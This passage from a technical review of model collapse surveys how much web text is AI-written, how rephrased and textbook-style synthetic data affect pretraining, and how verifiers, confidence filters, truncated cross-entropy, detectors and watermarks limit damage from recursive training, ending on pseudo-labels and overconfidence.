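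The noise pushed pictures of other items just far enough for the classifier to call them bags, and it pushed typical bags away from the centre of their category. The total number of apparent bags held steady because the misclassified pictures replaced the typical bags. A developer who tracked only that total would have missed the problem, which occurred even though every generation included new real data.

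Zhang and colleagues also developed a way to estimate this risk without training a long series of models. They measure how one generation responds to different mixtures of data, then calculate the chance that the typical cases will be below half their original share at the end of six generations. A series that falls below half earlier but recovers does not count as a failure. For nine of ten simple generators, the estimates were off by 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points on average. For the tenth, a diffusion model whose behaviour changed from one generation to the next, they were off by 16 points. The models in these tests had only 128 training examples each, so the method remains untested at the scale of a commercial model.

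Researchers on both sides now accept that repeatedly replacing real data with synthetic data does serious damage, and that keeping the real data greatly reduces it. They also agree that unfiltered synthetic data are a poor substitute for new real data when real data are plentiful. They disagree about how much the remaining loss matters. Dohmatob and colleagues consider a model collapsed if it stops improving with more data, because the industry depends on that improvement. Schaeffer and colleagues do not argue for any one definition, but they think synthetic data on the web are unlikely to make future models useless. They predict that the average error will neither rise catastrophically nor grow without limit, although the benefit of more data may change.

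Even Schaeffer and colleagues expect losses in the tails of the distribution. They predict that some rare data and some whole groups will disappear, and say that nobody knows how many or how fast. Average error is a poor way to measure these losses, because a model that fails on every one of the rarest 1% of cases loses at most one percentage point of overall accuracy.

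## Synthetic text on the web and in large-scale pretraining, 2025 to 2026

How far the theory of model collapse applies to real models depends on how much machine-written text they train on and how that text affects them.

### How much of the web is machine-written

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Pew Research Center, examined 490,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use for training text. The pages were 10,000 random picks from each of 49 crawls between January 2021 and July 2026. The detector Open Pangram scored each page from 0 (human) to 1 (AI), and the study counted a score of 0.2 or more as a sign that AI had written or substantially edited the text. In the July 2026 sample, 10% of all pages reached that score, as did 35% of those with a publication date after ChatGPT's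 release in November 2022.

The two figures differ because a crawl collects whatever is online, including pages that people wrote long before chatbots existed. The figures would be consistent if about 29% of all pages were newer than ChatGPT, since 0.29 × 35% is roughly 10%. But according to the Pew Research Center's methodology, only 10% to 15% of pages have a date, and those pages are not a random subset. The 35% is therefore based on at most 1,500 pages and may not hold for new pages in general.

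The detector also flagged about 1% of .com pages from 2021, when there was very little AI text. A commercial version of the same detector flagged almost none of the early pages, so most of that 1% was probably human writing. If the error rate has stayed the same, about 90 of the 1,000 pages flagged in July 2026 are false alarms. As with the earlier medical test, a flag is more reliable now that AI text is more common. On .edu pages, the detector flagged about 0.5% in 2021 and 1% in 2026, so false alarms could make up half of the pages flagged there in 2026.

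Detectors also miss AI text. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) tried to correct for both misses and false alarms. They sampled 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 crawls, and measured false alarms on the crawls from before 2022 and misses on collections of known AI text. They estimated that in August 2026, 24% of all pages and 32.8% of English-only pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text.

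That is more than three times Pew's figure for English, although both figures come from the same archive and the same open detector. The detector's misses explain little of the gap. Visokay and colleagues found that it caught about 73% of fully AI-written English texts from collections it had not trained on. With that sensitivity and a 1% false alarm rate, the prevalence formula used earlier for patients raises Pew's 10% to about 13%.

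The two teams also used different methods. Visokay and colleagues included only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, 58% of the pages captured, and set the detector to flag text more readily. At that setting it flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022, so their estimate depends more on subtracting false alarms correctly. It is unclear how much each difference contributes to the gap between the two estimates. A range of 10% to 33% for English pages is a fairer summary than either figure alone.

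### From a web page to a training set

Before training on pages from Common Crawl, developers remove duplicates, filter out pages that look like junk, and give some sources more weight than others. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tested this kind of filtering on pages made by Nepenthes, a tool some website owners use to trap crawlers in an endless maze of nonsense. A simple model generates the text, picking each word based on the few before it. When the researchers rebuilt the filters of FineWeb, a public training set made from Common Crawl, 3.0% of the archived maze pages got through. They then searched FineWeb itself and found one such page, which the language filter had classified as English with a confidence of 0.985.

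Fluent chatbot text probably gets through much more often, because these filters mostly check surface quality. The amount in a training set also depends on how the developer weights different sources. Visokay and colleagues estimated that AI text appeared on 27.5% of pages from the least-linked 90% of sites, but on 11.6% of pages from the roughly 900 most-linked sites, so a developer who favours established sources would collect less of it. But AI text was about twice as common on pages of 300 words or more as on pages under 150 words, so it probably makes up a larger share of the words a model trains on than the page counts suggest.

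The detectors use one category, "written or edited by AI", for very different kinds of text. A scientist who asks a chatbot to correct the grammar in a paper reporting a new result adds information that no model had. A site that generates a thousand travel guides may add no new information, and only this second kind of text resembles the synthetic data in the collapse experiments.

In the theory of accumulation, the share of AI text in each new batch matters more than its share of the whole web. In Turgeman and Tirer's Gaussian model, error falls at the normal rate as long as less than half of each batch is synthetic. The 35% share for newer pages is below that threshold, but Visokay and colleagues cite a count by Graphite in which nearly half of English-language articles were mostly AI-written. The threshold comes from fitting a bell curve, so it is at best a rough guide for language models.

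### Less variety, but no clear rise in errors

To study how AI text is changing the web's content, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, drew 33 monthly samples of newly published English-language sites from the Internet Archive, covering August 2022 to May 2025. By May 2025, a commercial detector classified about 35% of new sites as AI-generated or AI-assisted.

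To measure variety of content, the researchers used a language model to turn each text into a list of 384 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Pairs of AI sites had an average similarity of 0.070, 33% higher than the 0.053 for pairs of human-written sites. Average similarity also tended to be higher in months with more AI text, with a correlation of 0.47.

They found no significant correlation between the amount of AI text and either factual errors (−0.19) or similarity of style (0.24). Most Americans in their survey expected AI text to increase both. But with only 33 months of data, a correlation has to reach about 0.34 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect on style.

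The evidence on accuracy is even weaker. Fifty people each checked factual claims from five articles, so the sample was at most 250 articles, or fewer than eight a month. The AI share also rose steadily over the period, so anything else that changed steadily would be correlated with it. The direct comparison of AI and human sites avoids that problem, but the two groups may cover different subjects.

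If the result holds, models trained on newer crawls learn from less varied text, whether or not that text is less accurate. Their loss on this text would not reveal a problem, because repetitive text is easier to predict.

AI text could also make new models overconfident. Suppose the right answer to some kind of question is A 60% of the time and B the rest, and human-written pages give A and B in those proportions. Suppose also that post-training has made assistants always answer A. If assistants write a third of the pages, 73% of all pages give A. A new base model that is perfectly calibrated on this text will be 73% confident in A, which is 13 points too high. None of these surveys tested for this effect.

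### Rephrased web pages and invented textbooks

Developers also produce synthetic text on purpose. In the largest public experiment, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained more than 1,000 language models from scratch, with up to 3 billion parameters and on up to 200 billion tokens of text. The largest had 24 times as many parameters as OPT-125M, the model used in the early collapse experiments.

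They compared ordinary web text from Common Crawl with two kinds of synthetic text, both written by Mistral 7B, a small open model. For the rephrased text, the model rewrote web pages, either in a clear, encyclopedic style or as questions and answers. For the textbook-style text, it wrote new chapters with explanations, examples and exercises from keywords or outlines drawn from the web.

They trained models on each kind alone and on mixtures that were one-third or two-thirds synthetic, then measured the loss on 15 collections of human text, including Wikipedia. The table compares the models with a billion parameters to models of the same size trained on the same amount of web text alone.

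| Training data | Loss compared with web text alone |
|---|---|
| Rephrased text only | Not significantly better |
| One-third or two-thirds rephrased | Lower |
| Textbooks only | Notably higher |
| One-third textbooks | Lower beyond about 20 billion tokens |
| Two-thirds textbooks | Higher |

With larger amounts of data, models trained on one-third rephrased text reached a given loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. At 10 times faster, 20 billion tokens of the mixture would reach the same loss as 200 billion tokens of web text. The difference in loss is much smaller than this speedup might suggest, because adding data reduces loss slowly. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.50, of which more data could remove 0.30, and that part shrinks in proportion to D^−0.3, where D is the amount of data. Five times as much data then lowers the loss only to 2.39.

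In a finer search with about 400 more models and ten different proportions, the best share of encyclopedia-style text was around 30% at every scale tested. The best share for questions and answers fell from about 50% in small runs to 30% in larger ones, while for textbooks it was often below 5% in small runs and rose with scale.

When Kang and colleagues increased the model size but kept the data at 50 billion tokens, the mixture with two-thirds rephrased text fell slightly behind the one with one-third, and the synthetic textbooks' advantage over web text seemed to shrink. The 30% figure may therefore not apply to leading models, which are far larger than 3 billion parameters.

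A stronger generator did not always help. Text rephrased by Llama 3 8B was more useful than text from the 3-billion-parameter version, but the 70-billion version did no better than the 8B with questions and answers and consistently worse with encyclopedia-style text. In the theory of strong collapse, a more accurate generator does less damage. For rephrasing, other qualities also seem to matter, such as how varied the output is.

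### Why rephrasing loses less

When a generator rephrases a page, the page supplies the information. Suppose only one web page says that a village bridge was rebuilt in 1911, and the generator has never learned this. It will omit the fact or make up a date if asked to write a textbook chapter on bridges, but it can copy the date if asked to rewrite the page. The limit that Dohmatob and colleagues derived for generators with missing tails applies to the textbook chapter, but not to facts that the generator can copy from a page.

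The wording still comes from the generator, which may explain why Kang and colleagues found a slightly narrower vocabulary in the synthetic text. Rewriting also loses some details. If each round preserves 90% of rare details, one round loses 10% of them, but ten successive rounds would leave only about 35%. The best results came from mixing in the original pages, which limits this loss.

### How far the results count against collapse

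Kang and colleagues conclude that rephrased text showed no sign of collapse, but that mixtures with textbook-style text showed the patterns that collapse theory predicts, with notably higher loss on many kinds of text, especially in small training runs. Their own curves make the second conclusion doubtful. In strong model collapse, synthetic data do little harm at first but hold the model back more as the dataset grows. The mixture with one-third textbook-style text was instead worse in small runs and better in large ones.

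The experiment does not refute Dohmatob and colleagues' theory of strong collapse, which assumes that the real training data come from the same distribution as the test data. Kang and colleagues' real data were unfiltered web pages, a poor match for their 15 test collections, most of which are much cleaner. Rewriting a messy page in clear prose may help for the same reason as filtering out bad pages, and the speed-up might be smaller against the carefully filtered web text that developers normally use. However, the raw web text was closer in word frequencies to the test collections than any of the synthetic text was, which does not fit this explanation neatly.

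They also estimated the loss that each mixture would approach with unlimited data and model size. The estimate was lowest for the mixture with one-third encyclopedia-style text and highest for web text alone. Their formula had used smaller runs to predict the loss at 200 billion tokens to within about 0.4%, but these estimates extrapolate much further.

These results cover only one generation, because nobody trained further models on the new models' output, a limitation that Kang and colleagues acknowledge. They also judged the models almost entirely by loss and did not measure calibration separately, so they could have missed any increase in overconfidence on rare subjects while average loss improved.

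### What the leading laboratories disclose

Leading laboratories confirm that they train on synthetic data but give few details. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of a model released in 2026, Anthropic lists "synthetic data generated by other models" alongside web text and other datasets. It mentions removing duplicates and classifying the data, but does not name the other models in the card.

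The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides a standard form for it. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, including the original model of November 2025 and later ones such as Gemini 3.5 Flash. Google reports that it used publicly available Gemini 3 models to generate synthetic training data and may also have used internal ones.

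If later models in the family learned from the output of earlier ones, this is literally recursive training, though with filtering and much other data. Google also trains on users' chats with its Gemini apps but does not specify whether that includes the model's replies.

On the form, developers state which models generated the data but not how much those models generated. Even for the training text as a whole, developers only choose one of three size bands, and the middle band runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. The law's purpose partly explains this lack of detail. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes that purpose as helping people exercise their rights, especially over copyright and personal data. The form was not designed to track how many generations of models contributed to a dataset.

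Many developers had not used it by mid-2026. Maynard, who collects the summaries, found them for eleven models from seven providers, including Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, but found none from Anthropic, Mistral or xAI. A company that has filed one summary may not have filed one for every model. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra among the models for which the lab could find no summary.

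Technical reports give more detail about methods. According to Kang and colleagues, Microsoft's Phi models were the first production-grade models to use textbook-style data in pretraining. The Phi-4 technical report argues that such data improve reasoning when more ordinary web text would help little, but it also acknowledges weaker factual knowledge and a greater risk of made-up answers. That fits the bridge example, because a generator can produce a valid logic exercise much more easily than a correct date. Kang and colleagues also cite Meta's 2025 description of a separate stage between pretraining and post-training that uses synthetic reasoning examples.

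### Has a deployed model collapsed?

None of these studies identifies a deployed model that has collapsed. Kang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that catastrophic failures were not yet widespread and that large-scale evidence from practical pretraining was limited. Dolezal and colleagues call collapse an "empirical concern" because of the amount of AI text they found, but they measured websites and did not test models trained on them.

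The absence of a known case is good evidence against sudden, general failure, which users would notice. It is much weaker evidence against a gradual loss of rare knowledge or variety. Detecting such a loss would require comparing two models that differ only in whether they trained on synthetic text. Laboratories don't publish such pairs for their largest models, and successive releases also differ in size, design, data cleaning and post-training. A newer model could lose some rare knowledge because of synthetic data and still score higher on every benchmark because of the other changes.

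Post-training makes the cause even harder to identify because it raises confidence and can make answers more uniform, and both changes could be mistaken for effects of recursive training. Testing base models would avoid some of this confusion, but laboratories often release only the post-trained model. Dolezal and colleagues expect web pollution to affect mainly pretraining, because post-training relies mostly on newly generated data. A rise in overconfidence between two releases would therefore be weak evidence of damage from web pollution.

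There is also no clear sequence of generations to study. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) points out that formal analyses treat recursive training as a single chain, while real models form a network. A page written by one company's chatbot can enter every other company's training data, alongside text from models several years older. Some of the models' mistakes may cancel out, as in an ensemble, but any they share will remain. Dolezal and colleagues consider it an open question whether the damage seen when a model trains on its own output persists in such a mixture.

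The web text used as a standard for comparison is also changing. Bestvater and colleagues found that the use of em dashes on pages published since ChatGPT's release rose from 5.8 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 11.2 in early 2026. A new model that uses more of them may therefore be reproducing the current web accurately. To tell whether it has also lost accuracy on human writing, researchers would need to test it on human text from before 2022 and separate the effects of AI text from ordinary changes in what people write about.

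## Selecting and verifying synthetic data, 2024 to 2026

Most of the early collapse experiments trained each new model on the previous model's unfiltered output. Developers usually discard some of this output by running generated code against tests, having another model grade the answers, or asking people to reject bad pictures. Researchers call the person, program or model that decides what to keep a verifier.

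### What a verifier adds

Suppose a generator answers 1,000 questions and gets 600 right. A verifier accepts 90% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. That leaves 540 right answers and 80 wrong ones, so 87% of the accepted answers are right. To reach 87% by dilution instead, the developer would have to add 2,100 answers known to be right, because all 400 wrong ones would stay in the data.

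Selection achieves more because the verifier adds information that the generator lacks about which answers are wrong. A verifier that shares the generator's mistakes adds much less. If it accepts 80% of the wrong answers, the selected set contains 540 right answers and 320 wrong ones, so only 63% are right.

In terms of odds, with φ as the share of right answers that the verifier accepts and ψ as the share of wrong ones,

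odds after selection = odds before × (φ / ψ)

The ratio φ/ψ is 4.5 for the good verifier and 1.125 for the one that shares the generator's errors. A verifier that accepts only 9% of right answers and 2% of wrong ones also has a ratio of 4.5. It produces a set with the same share of right answers as the good verifier's, but only a tenth as large. The smaller size may not matter to a developer who can easily generate more answers.

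### When an imperfect verifier is enough

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out how good a verifier has to be in a simplified setting. A linear classifier chooses between two answers and learns from unlimited synthetic labels, a share p of which are wrong. They proved that the classifier matches the best possible one if p is below

p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

and gets everything backwards if p is above it. This is the point at which half of the accepted labels are wrong. With the good verifier above, p* is 82%, so the generator could be wrong four times out of five. With the poor one it is 53%, barely better than the 50% that applies with no verifier at all.

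The jump from perfect to useless depends on the assumptions that data is unlimited and that errors behave like random noise. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) objects to the second assumption because a real generator's errors follow from what it has learned. Suppose a generator is always wrong about one tropical disease and the verifier lets a fifth of those answers through. Every accepted answer about that disease is then wrong, even if 87% of the whole set is right.

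Feng and colleagues also tested the idea on harder tasks. They trained a transformer on 200,000 examples to calculate the eigenvalues of small matrices, a task where a program can check the answers. Its answers were within 1% of the truth 20.2% of the time. When it produced 50 candidates per problem, at least one was that accurate for 60.4% of problems, but the model often failed to pick it out. The candidate it rated most probable was accurate only 19.2% of the time.

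A new model trained on ten million unfiltered answers from the generator, 50 times the size of the original training set, was worse than the generator. New models trained on answers selected by a perfect verifier were nearly twice as accurate as the generator. The new models began to beat the generator at a p* of about 0.65, which corresponds to a verifier that accepts every right answer and 54% of the wrong ones.

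A second experiment used news summaries. Llama 2 7B was trained on an eighth of a collection of 307,000 articles with professional summaries, then used to summarise all the articles. Selecting the generated summaries that shared the most words with the professional ones worked best. Training on the top eighth gave better results than training on all the professional summaries. But this verifier needed a human summary of every article, which synthetic data are supposed to replace.

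The other two verifiers did not use human summaries. Llama 3 wrote better summaries than Llama 2, but when it selected the summaries to which it assigned the highest probability, it did hardly better than random selection. Llama 2 did better when selecting from its own output, and the resulting model beat the original generator. A stronger model is therefore not necessarily a better verifier. Measured values of p* predicted how the verifiers ranked, so a developer can compare verifiers on a small labelled sample before training.

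Llama 2's success is weak evidence that a model can improve by itself. Feng and colleagues point out that the generator had been trained on only an eighth of the articles, so the rest contained new information. Self-selection also favoured summaries that were easy to learn.

### Verifiers that share the generator's blind spots

Programmers can verify code by running it against tests, but a language model may have written those tests. *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025) warns of a closed loop in which only solutions that the verifier accepts survive, and correct but unusual ones are lost. It cites an earlier comparison in which filtering with model-written tests brought no improvement, and it finds that adding more tests without making them more sophisticated can do harm.

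The overlap is greatest when one model both generates and verifies the data. *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play* (2025) argues that the verifier then inherits the generator's biases unless strong outside checks correct them.

*Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) makes self-checking stricter by splitting it into three steps. The model guesses the question from the answer and compares its guess with the original question, looks for factual, arithmetic or logical errors, and judges whether the answer is complete. The developer can repeat each step several times, and an answer has to pass every time.

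Repetition removes only errors that the model sometimes rejects. With three repeats, there are nine judgements. A wrong answer that passes each one half the time, independently, passes all nine in 0.2% of cases, but a wrong answer in which the model is firmly confident passes every time. Requiring an answer to pass all nine also discards good data, since a right answer that passes each judgement 95% of the time passes all nine only 63% of the time.

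### Why the gains level off or reverse

A verifier's remaining errors matter more with each round. In the first example, the verifier accepted 80 wrong answers. If it always judges the same answer the same way, a second pass will accept all 80 again, and the set will stay 87% correct.

Yi and colleagues analysed retraining on verified synthetic data for linear regression. Their verifier has its own estimate of the true parameters and accepts a synthetic example if its label is close enough to that estimate's prediction. In the first round, the verifier reduces random error by removing erratic examples, but it also pulls the model towards its own bias. Retraining helps if the reduction in random error is larger than the effect of this bias.

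The model provably converges on the verifier's estimate over many rounds, provided that the number of accepted examples keeps growing. Each round adds noise to the previous estimate, but with a verifier, each round also shrinks the distance to the verifier's estimate by some factor.

Suppose the true value is 10, the verifier's estimate is 11 and the first model's is 8. If each round halves the distance to 11, and sampling noise is negligible, the model passes close to the truth and then moves away again:

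| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's estimate | 8 | 9.5 | 10.25 | 10.63 | 10.81 | 11 |
| Error | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 1 |

If the first model had started at 13, its error would have fallen steadily from 3 and levelled off at 1. With a stricter verifier, the model reaches 11 sooner but still settles there. It settles at the true value only if the verifier is unbiased.

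Yi and colleagues found the same pattern with an image generator. They trained it on 500 images of handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on the tenth of its output that a second network, the verifier, rated most realistic. They selected images separately for each digit because the easiest digits would otherwise have crowded out the rest. When the verifier was trained on 60,000 real images, the generator's FID score (lower is better) improved quickly and then levelled off, reaching 21.2 at best. Verifiers trained on fewer images produced smaller gains. Quality declined with the weakest verifiers, and retraining on unfiltered output damaged it severely.

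A generator trained directly on the 60,000 images scored 17.6. The verifier had transferred much of its information about real digits, but using the same images for training would have worked better. Verification is most useful when outputs are easy to check but real examples are hard to obtain, as with proofs or programs, or when the verifier's own training data are unavailable.

### Confidence filtering and biased selection

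Some theoretical results look contradictory. *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved that a model can avoid collapse by filtering its output according to its own internal confidence, even with no real data after the start and no outside verifier. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) proved that selection can cause collapse even when all earlier data stay in the pool.

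Fu and colleagues filter samples by the model's confidence. Qiao and colleagues assume a score that peaks at one fixed target, and their filter always keeps the share of samples closest to it. They have in mind a hospital or bank that checks synthetic records against its own small, unrepresentative collection, but their assumption also covers choosing the answer people like best.

The two groups also mean different things by collapse. Fu and colleagues mean a progressive decline in performance, which they rule out by bounding the error, while Qiao and colleagues mean the loss of variance. A hospital's model could become very good at producing records like the hospital's own while losing the ability to produce records of any other kind of patient.

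This can happen quickly. Suppose the data follow a bell curve, the filter's target is the curve's mean, and the filter keeps the half of the samples closest to it. Those samples have only 14% of the original variance. If each model trains only on its predecessor's selected output, almost no variance remains after a few generations. If the data accumulate in equal batches instead, the variance falls to about 14% after ten generations and 2% after 100, whereas unfiltered accumulation preserved more than 98% in the earlier Gaussian example. The real data stay in the pool, but their share shrinks as batches with an ever narrower range are added.

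Qiao and colleagues found that, in general, the variance under accumulation falls at least as fast as t^(−ψ), where t is the number of generations and ψ measures how strongly the filter narrows the data. This ψ is unrelated to the one above and is about 0.86 in this example.

Confidence filtering would cause the same narrowing if confidence measured only how typical an output was, because the most probable samples from a bell curve are the ones nearest its mean. A confidence filter can therefore protect a model only to the extent that confidence separates good outputs from bad ones, an ability called discrimination. This ability varied in tests by Feng and colleagues. The eigenvalue model's confidence did not help it choose between candidate answers, while Llama 2's helped it choose between summaries.

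Qiao and colleagues also trained diffusion models for ten rounds. They divided real images unevenly among ten parties, used one party's images as the reference for selection, and kept a quarter of the generated images each round. The original training images never entered the pool, which makes the test harsher than ordinary accumulation. In the table, recall measures variety, so higher is better.

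| Selection | CIFAR-10 objects, FID | CIFAR-10 objects, recall | CelebA faces, FID | CelebA faces, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 106 | 0.48 | 96 | 0.28 |
| Closest to the local average | 116 | 0.35 | 87 | 0.46 |
| Matching the local spread | 115 | 0.47 | 92 | 0.51 |
| Shared reference | 71 | 0.58 | 69 | 0.71 |

Selecting by a local reference was worse than choosing at random on the object images but better on the face images, even for variety, so a biased reference does not always do harm within ten rounds. The shared reference did best on both. With it, all ten parties score the images through intermediate datasets, so none has to reveal its own pictures, and the selection favours sets that cover everyone's data.

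### Truncated cross-entropy

Another remedy changes how a model learns from the data, without changing the data. *ForTIFAI* (Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that a language model assigns higher probabilities to text it wrote than to text it has not seen, partly because common ways of generating text favour probable tokens. High confidence can therefore serve as a rough sign that a token came from a model, even when the text is not labelled as synthetic.

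Their loss function, truncated cross-entropy, works as follows:

1. The model reads the training text and gives a probability p to each token that actually comes next.
2. If p is at or below a threshold, 0.9 in the main experiments, the loss is the usual −ln p.
3. If p is above the threshold, the loss is zero, and the model learns nothing from that token.

For three tokens with probabilities of 0.97, 0.60 and 0.05, ordinary cross-entropy gives losses of 0.03, 0.51 and 3.00. The truncated version sets the first loss to zero and leaves the others unchanged. This change is small, but synthetic text contains many high-probability tokens, and under ordinary cross-entropy each one makes the model slightly more confident in what it already predicts.

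In the Gaussian version of the argument, the outcome depends on the threshold. Suppose biased sampling shrinks the variance by 10% per generation. Dropping the 10% of samples closest to the mean raises the variance of the rest by about 11%, which cancels the loss. Dropping 20% raises it by 24%, so the variance grows by 12% per generation and triples in ten. Similarly, in simulations by Shabgahi and colleagues, a well-chosen threshold delayed the collapse, and one that was too low could make the variance grow without limit.

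The researchers tested the method on Llama 3 and Gemma 3 language models with about a billion parameters. In each of six stages, the latest model rewrote all the earlier training text, and they added a fixed amount of new human text. The share of human text in the training data fell from 100% to about a sixth.

Their main result is that models trained with truncated cross-entropy tolerate 2.3 times more synthetic data before they collapse, although the paper's conclusion gives the figure as 1.7. Collapse here means only that a model scored below 75% on a test where guessing would score 50%. For the test, the researchers wrote questions about facts in the first slice of text, which the models had rewritten most often, and checked whether a model gave the true continuation a higher probability than a false one. Llama 3.2 1B failed between the first and second rewriting with ordinary cross-entropy,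 and lasted until about the third with the truncated version.

The benefit was smaller on broader tests. After five rounds of training on a mixture of encyclopedia text, commonsense questions and mathematics, Llama's average score was 55.5% with the method and 52.9% without it, and Gemma's was 50.8% and 50.0%. The method also improved most scores when all the training text was human-written, so part of the gain may have little to do with synthetic data. It delays the loss of facts but does not stop it. It also cannot detect false statements, so an error to which the model assigns low probability still counts fully in the training loss.

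### Detectors, watermarks and corpus tests

If developers could identify synthetic text, they could remove it or give it less weight. The most direct way to identify it is with a classifier that evaluates one document at a time. Many of these classifiers, like truncated cross-entropy, rely on the fact that language models assign unusually high probability to generated text.

The detector used in the web surveys in the previous section caught about 73% of fully AI-written English texts, at a setting that also flagged 4.5% of pages from before 2022. If 300 of 1,000 pages are synthetic, filtering at these rates removes 219 of them and about 32 human pages, reducing the synthetic share from 30% to 11%. In the regression theory of strong collapse, the lasting error is proportional to the square of that share, so filtering would remove almost seven eighths of the error. But the synthetic pages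 that remain are the ones that most resemble human writing, and the human pages removed are not a random sample either.

A watermark is a signal that the developer builds into the text. In one common design, a secret key marks half the vocabulary at each step, and the generator slightly favours the marked tokens. Ordinary text of 200 tokens contains about 100 marked ones, with a standard deviation of 7. The probability of at least 140 occurring by chance is below one in ten million. In a text of 20 tokens, at least the same proportion would occur by chance about 6% of the time, so short passages are hard to identify.

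False alarms are thus very rare for long texts, but the method misses all text from models without a watermark, and rewording can erase the signal. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) lists watermark filtering among the proposed defences against collapse. Shabgahi and colleagues note that few developers have adopted it.

Corpus-level tests judge a whole collection, so errors on single documents can average out. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) combines three measurements: how varied the vocabulary is, how quickly the frequency of rare phrases drops off, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable the text is. The score is the distance between these measurements and their values for text known to be human.

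In tests on single documents from four small generators, the AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.96 when the scoring used no model from the generator's family. Each test had only 12 human and 12 generated documents. The largest generator had about 135 million parameters, so these figures are weak evidence about text from current models.

The rate of false alarms depended on how the threshold was set. With a simple threshold meant to flag 5% of clean text, the test flagged 21% of encyclopedic, legal and clinical samples, which are naturally repetitive. After the researchers set the threshold using a separate collection of 100 clean documents, the rate was between 4% and 7% in all six subject areas. However, most of these samples came from templates, and real documents vary more. Myakala and colleagues warn that writing by non-native speakers and plain-language material could also trigger false alarms.

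No one yet knows whether such filtering improves a model. In a small trial, 70% of the data was synthetic, but the model learned nearly all the test facts, so there was no damage for filtering to repair. Removing 75% of the data deleted some of the documents that contained the facts, and recall fell. No one has tried the test on the output of several generations of recursive training, either.

Detecting synthetic data matters less if a learning method can cope with a mixture in which real and synthetic examples aren't marked. In *Learning from Synthetic Data*, Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026) studied a classifier that is repeatedly retrained on all its data. In each new batch, the previous model labels a share α of the examples, and the rest have true labels. They proved that the standard approach, choosing the rule that makes the fewest errors on the training set, can stall when α is above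 one half. If 60% of new labels come from the previous model, then wherever that model is wrong, most new labels repeat its mistake.

Other algorithms can still learn the correct rule at any level of contamination below 100%, given unlimited computing time. The learner in this setting has kept its earlier models, so it can infer that a label is real if it contradicts the model that might have produced it. This inference rarely works on the web, where text comes from many models and most questions have several acceptable answers.

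### What each remedy needs and protects

| Remedy | What it needs | What it protects | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping real data | Stored or new real data | Average error | Rare cases can become rarer |
| Outside verifier | Labels, a program or a well-informed judge | Accuracy | The verifier's own errors persist |
| Confidence filter | Confidence that ranks good outputs above bad | Performance | Confident errors pass, and variety may shrink |
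| Shared reference | Real data from several parties | Variety | Cases that no party has |
| Truncated cross-entropy | A well-chosen threshold | Recall of facts, for longer | Surprising errors |
| Detector | Known human and AI text | The share of real data | Human-like synthetic text |
| Watermark | Cooperation from developers | The share of real data | Unmarked or reworded text |

Some of these remedies cover each other's gaps, so developers can combine them. Checking answers with a program protects accuracy, and choosing a fixed number of examples from each category, as Yi and colleagues did with the digits, keeps the easy categories from dominating the data. Detectors are more useful for finding human text to preserve than for judging quality, since a correct AI-written proof may be worth more than a careless human one.

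Selection can only choose from what the generator produces. If a model never mentions a rare disease, even a perfect verifier has no correct answers about it to accept. The missing cases have to come from real data or another source that still contains them.

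## What self-training does to confidence, from pseudo-labels to 2026

The remedies in the previous section aim to prevent collapse, and researchers mostly judged them by accuracy, variety or how many facts a model retained. A model can do well on all three and still be overconfident in its wrong answers. This is easiest to see in self-training, where a model trains on the answers it already rates as most likely.

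### Pseudo-labels and entropy minimisation

Labelling images is expensive. In *Pseudo-Label*, Lee (2013) proposed a simple way to train a network on both labelled and unlabelled images. The network trains on the labelled images as usual. For each unlabelled image, it trains on the class to which it currently assigns the highest probability, as if that were the true label. It recalculates these pseudo-labels at every update. Their weight in the loss starts at zero and rises slowly, so the network learns from the true labels first.

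Suppose a classifier gives each of 1,000 photographs a 70% probability of showing a cat and 30% of showing a dog, and 700 of them do show cats. It is calibrated. The pseudo-label for every photograph is "cat", with a probability of 100%. Cross-entropy training then widens the gap between the two scores in proportion to the difference between that target and the current probability, which is 0.3 at first. If each step widens the gap by exactly that difference, the confidence rises like this:

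| Training steps | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in "cat" | 70% | 76% | 87% | 92% |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

After ten steps, the classifier is overconfident by 22 points. Its accuracy has not changed, because "cat" was already its answer for every photograph.

Pseudo-labels can still improve accuracy when the images of each class form a cluster. A decision boundary that cuts through a cluster leaves many images with uncertain predictions. Making those predictions more certain moves the boundary into the gap between clusters, where it probably belongs. Grandvalet and Bengio had already used this idea in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization* (2004), which penalises the entropy of a model's predictions on unlabelled data. Lee argued that pseudo-labels have the same effect.

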